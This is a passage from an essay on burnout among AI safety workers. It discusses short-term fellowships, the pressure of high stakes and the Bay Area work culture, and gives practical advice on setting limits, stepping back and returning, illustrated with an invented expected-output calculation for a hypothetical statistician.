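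Much of the strain in AI safety may therefore have ordinary causes. Many newcomers go through a series of fellowships that each last a few months and require a new application. Of 647 people who had completed at least one of nine fellowships, about a fifth had done more than one. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, written after a summer in a shared office for AI safety organisations, also describes unclear expectations and senior colleagues who were excellent in an emergency but unreliable about routine work. An organisation can fix these problems even if people's feelings about extinction remain unresolved.

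But the stakes probably add to the risk of burnout. According to an experienced programme manager cited in the essay, burnout can be high even among people who don't work the longest hours, because the stakes make it harder to justify stopping. Stopping is harder still in the San Francisco Bay Area, where people can discuss AI at work, over lunch, at an evening event and then with their housemates. One well-connected resident, who had planned a major life change to join the field, burned out quickly, seemingly not from workload alone, and went back towards a more conventional career.

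These explanations imply different remedies. If insecure work is the main cause, the statistician is well protected as long as she keeps her malaria job during the search, and she should be wary of giving it up for a ten-week contract. If the main cause is that she can never justify stopping, a permanent job won't help much, and she will need friends who talk about something else. She would also do well to get emotional support from someone other than her manager and closest colleagues. She may find it hard to be honest with people who decide whether to renew her contract, and people who share her fears may not notice when those fears have got out of proportion.

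Help is available, but its benefits are uncertain. One charity that runs free peer-support groups based on cognitive behavioural therapy estimates that its own programme may add four to eight productive hours a week, but that estimate comes from people who chose to take part. Anyone who has felt hopeless for weeks, or has thought about suicide, should talk to a doctor straight away, before trying to become more productive.

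### Stepping back and coming back

Working a little less can get more done, even when there are only three years to work. Suppose that working flat out for three years gives the statistician a 40% chance of burning out halfway through and stopping. On average, she will do 2.4 years' worth of work. If she works 10% less and her chance of burning out falls to 10%, she will do about 2.57 years' worth. She will get more done on average as long as working 10% less brings the risk below about 22%.

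Working flat out does better if the decisive period ends after one year. It produces a full year's work, compared with 0.9 at the gentler pace, because the burnout would have come later. If one year and three years are equally likely, the two plans produce almost the same amount, at 1.70 and 1.73 years' work. These figures are invented, but they suggest that even someone who takes Rodriguez's deadline seriously gains little by exhausting herself unless she is fairly sure of it. If she treats every year as the last, she will keep overworking until she burns out.

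Setting limits is easier before starting a job than during a crisis. The statistician could write down which evenings she keeps free, how much leave she will take, and which signs of strain she has shown before, then tell her manager. Colleagues who know about the plan won't have to guess why she has gone quiet. She should also ask somebody who knew her before she took up AI to tell her if she becomes hard to talk to. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* suggests that old friends and relatives may see changes that newer colleagues miss.

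If she does need to step back, she has options short of leaving. She could drop the most draining project, go down to a day a week, or take a month off. She could also return to malaria research. Experienced people can often go back to an earlier profession, but someone who entered AI safety straight from university may have no earlier career to return to. That can make leaving feel impossible, even when it would be best for everyone.

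Someone taking a break needs to set a date for deciding what to do next, but she doesn't need to promise to return. If she is exhausted, she can easily mistake her tiredness for evidence that the work is pointless. If she still thinks it's pointless after two months of sleeping properly, she should take that conclusion seriously. If she wants to come back, she could start with one small task that someone has asked for, and see whether she looks forward to the next.

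The field makes staying enthusiastic harder than it needs to be, because it tracks how many people join better than what happens to them afterwards. A training programme can report another 30 graduates, but it is much harder to report that someone stayed useful for five years because she had a decent manager and went home at six.
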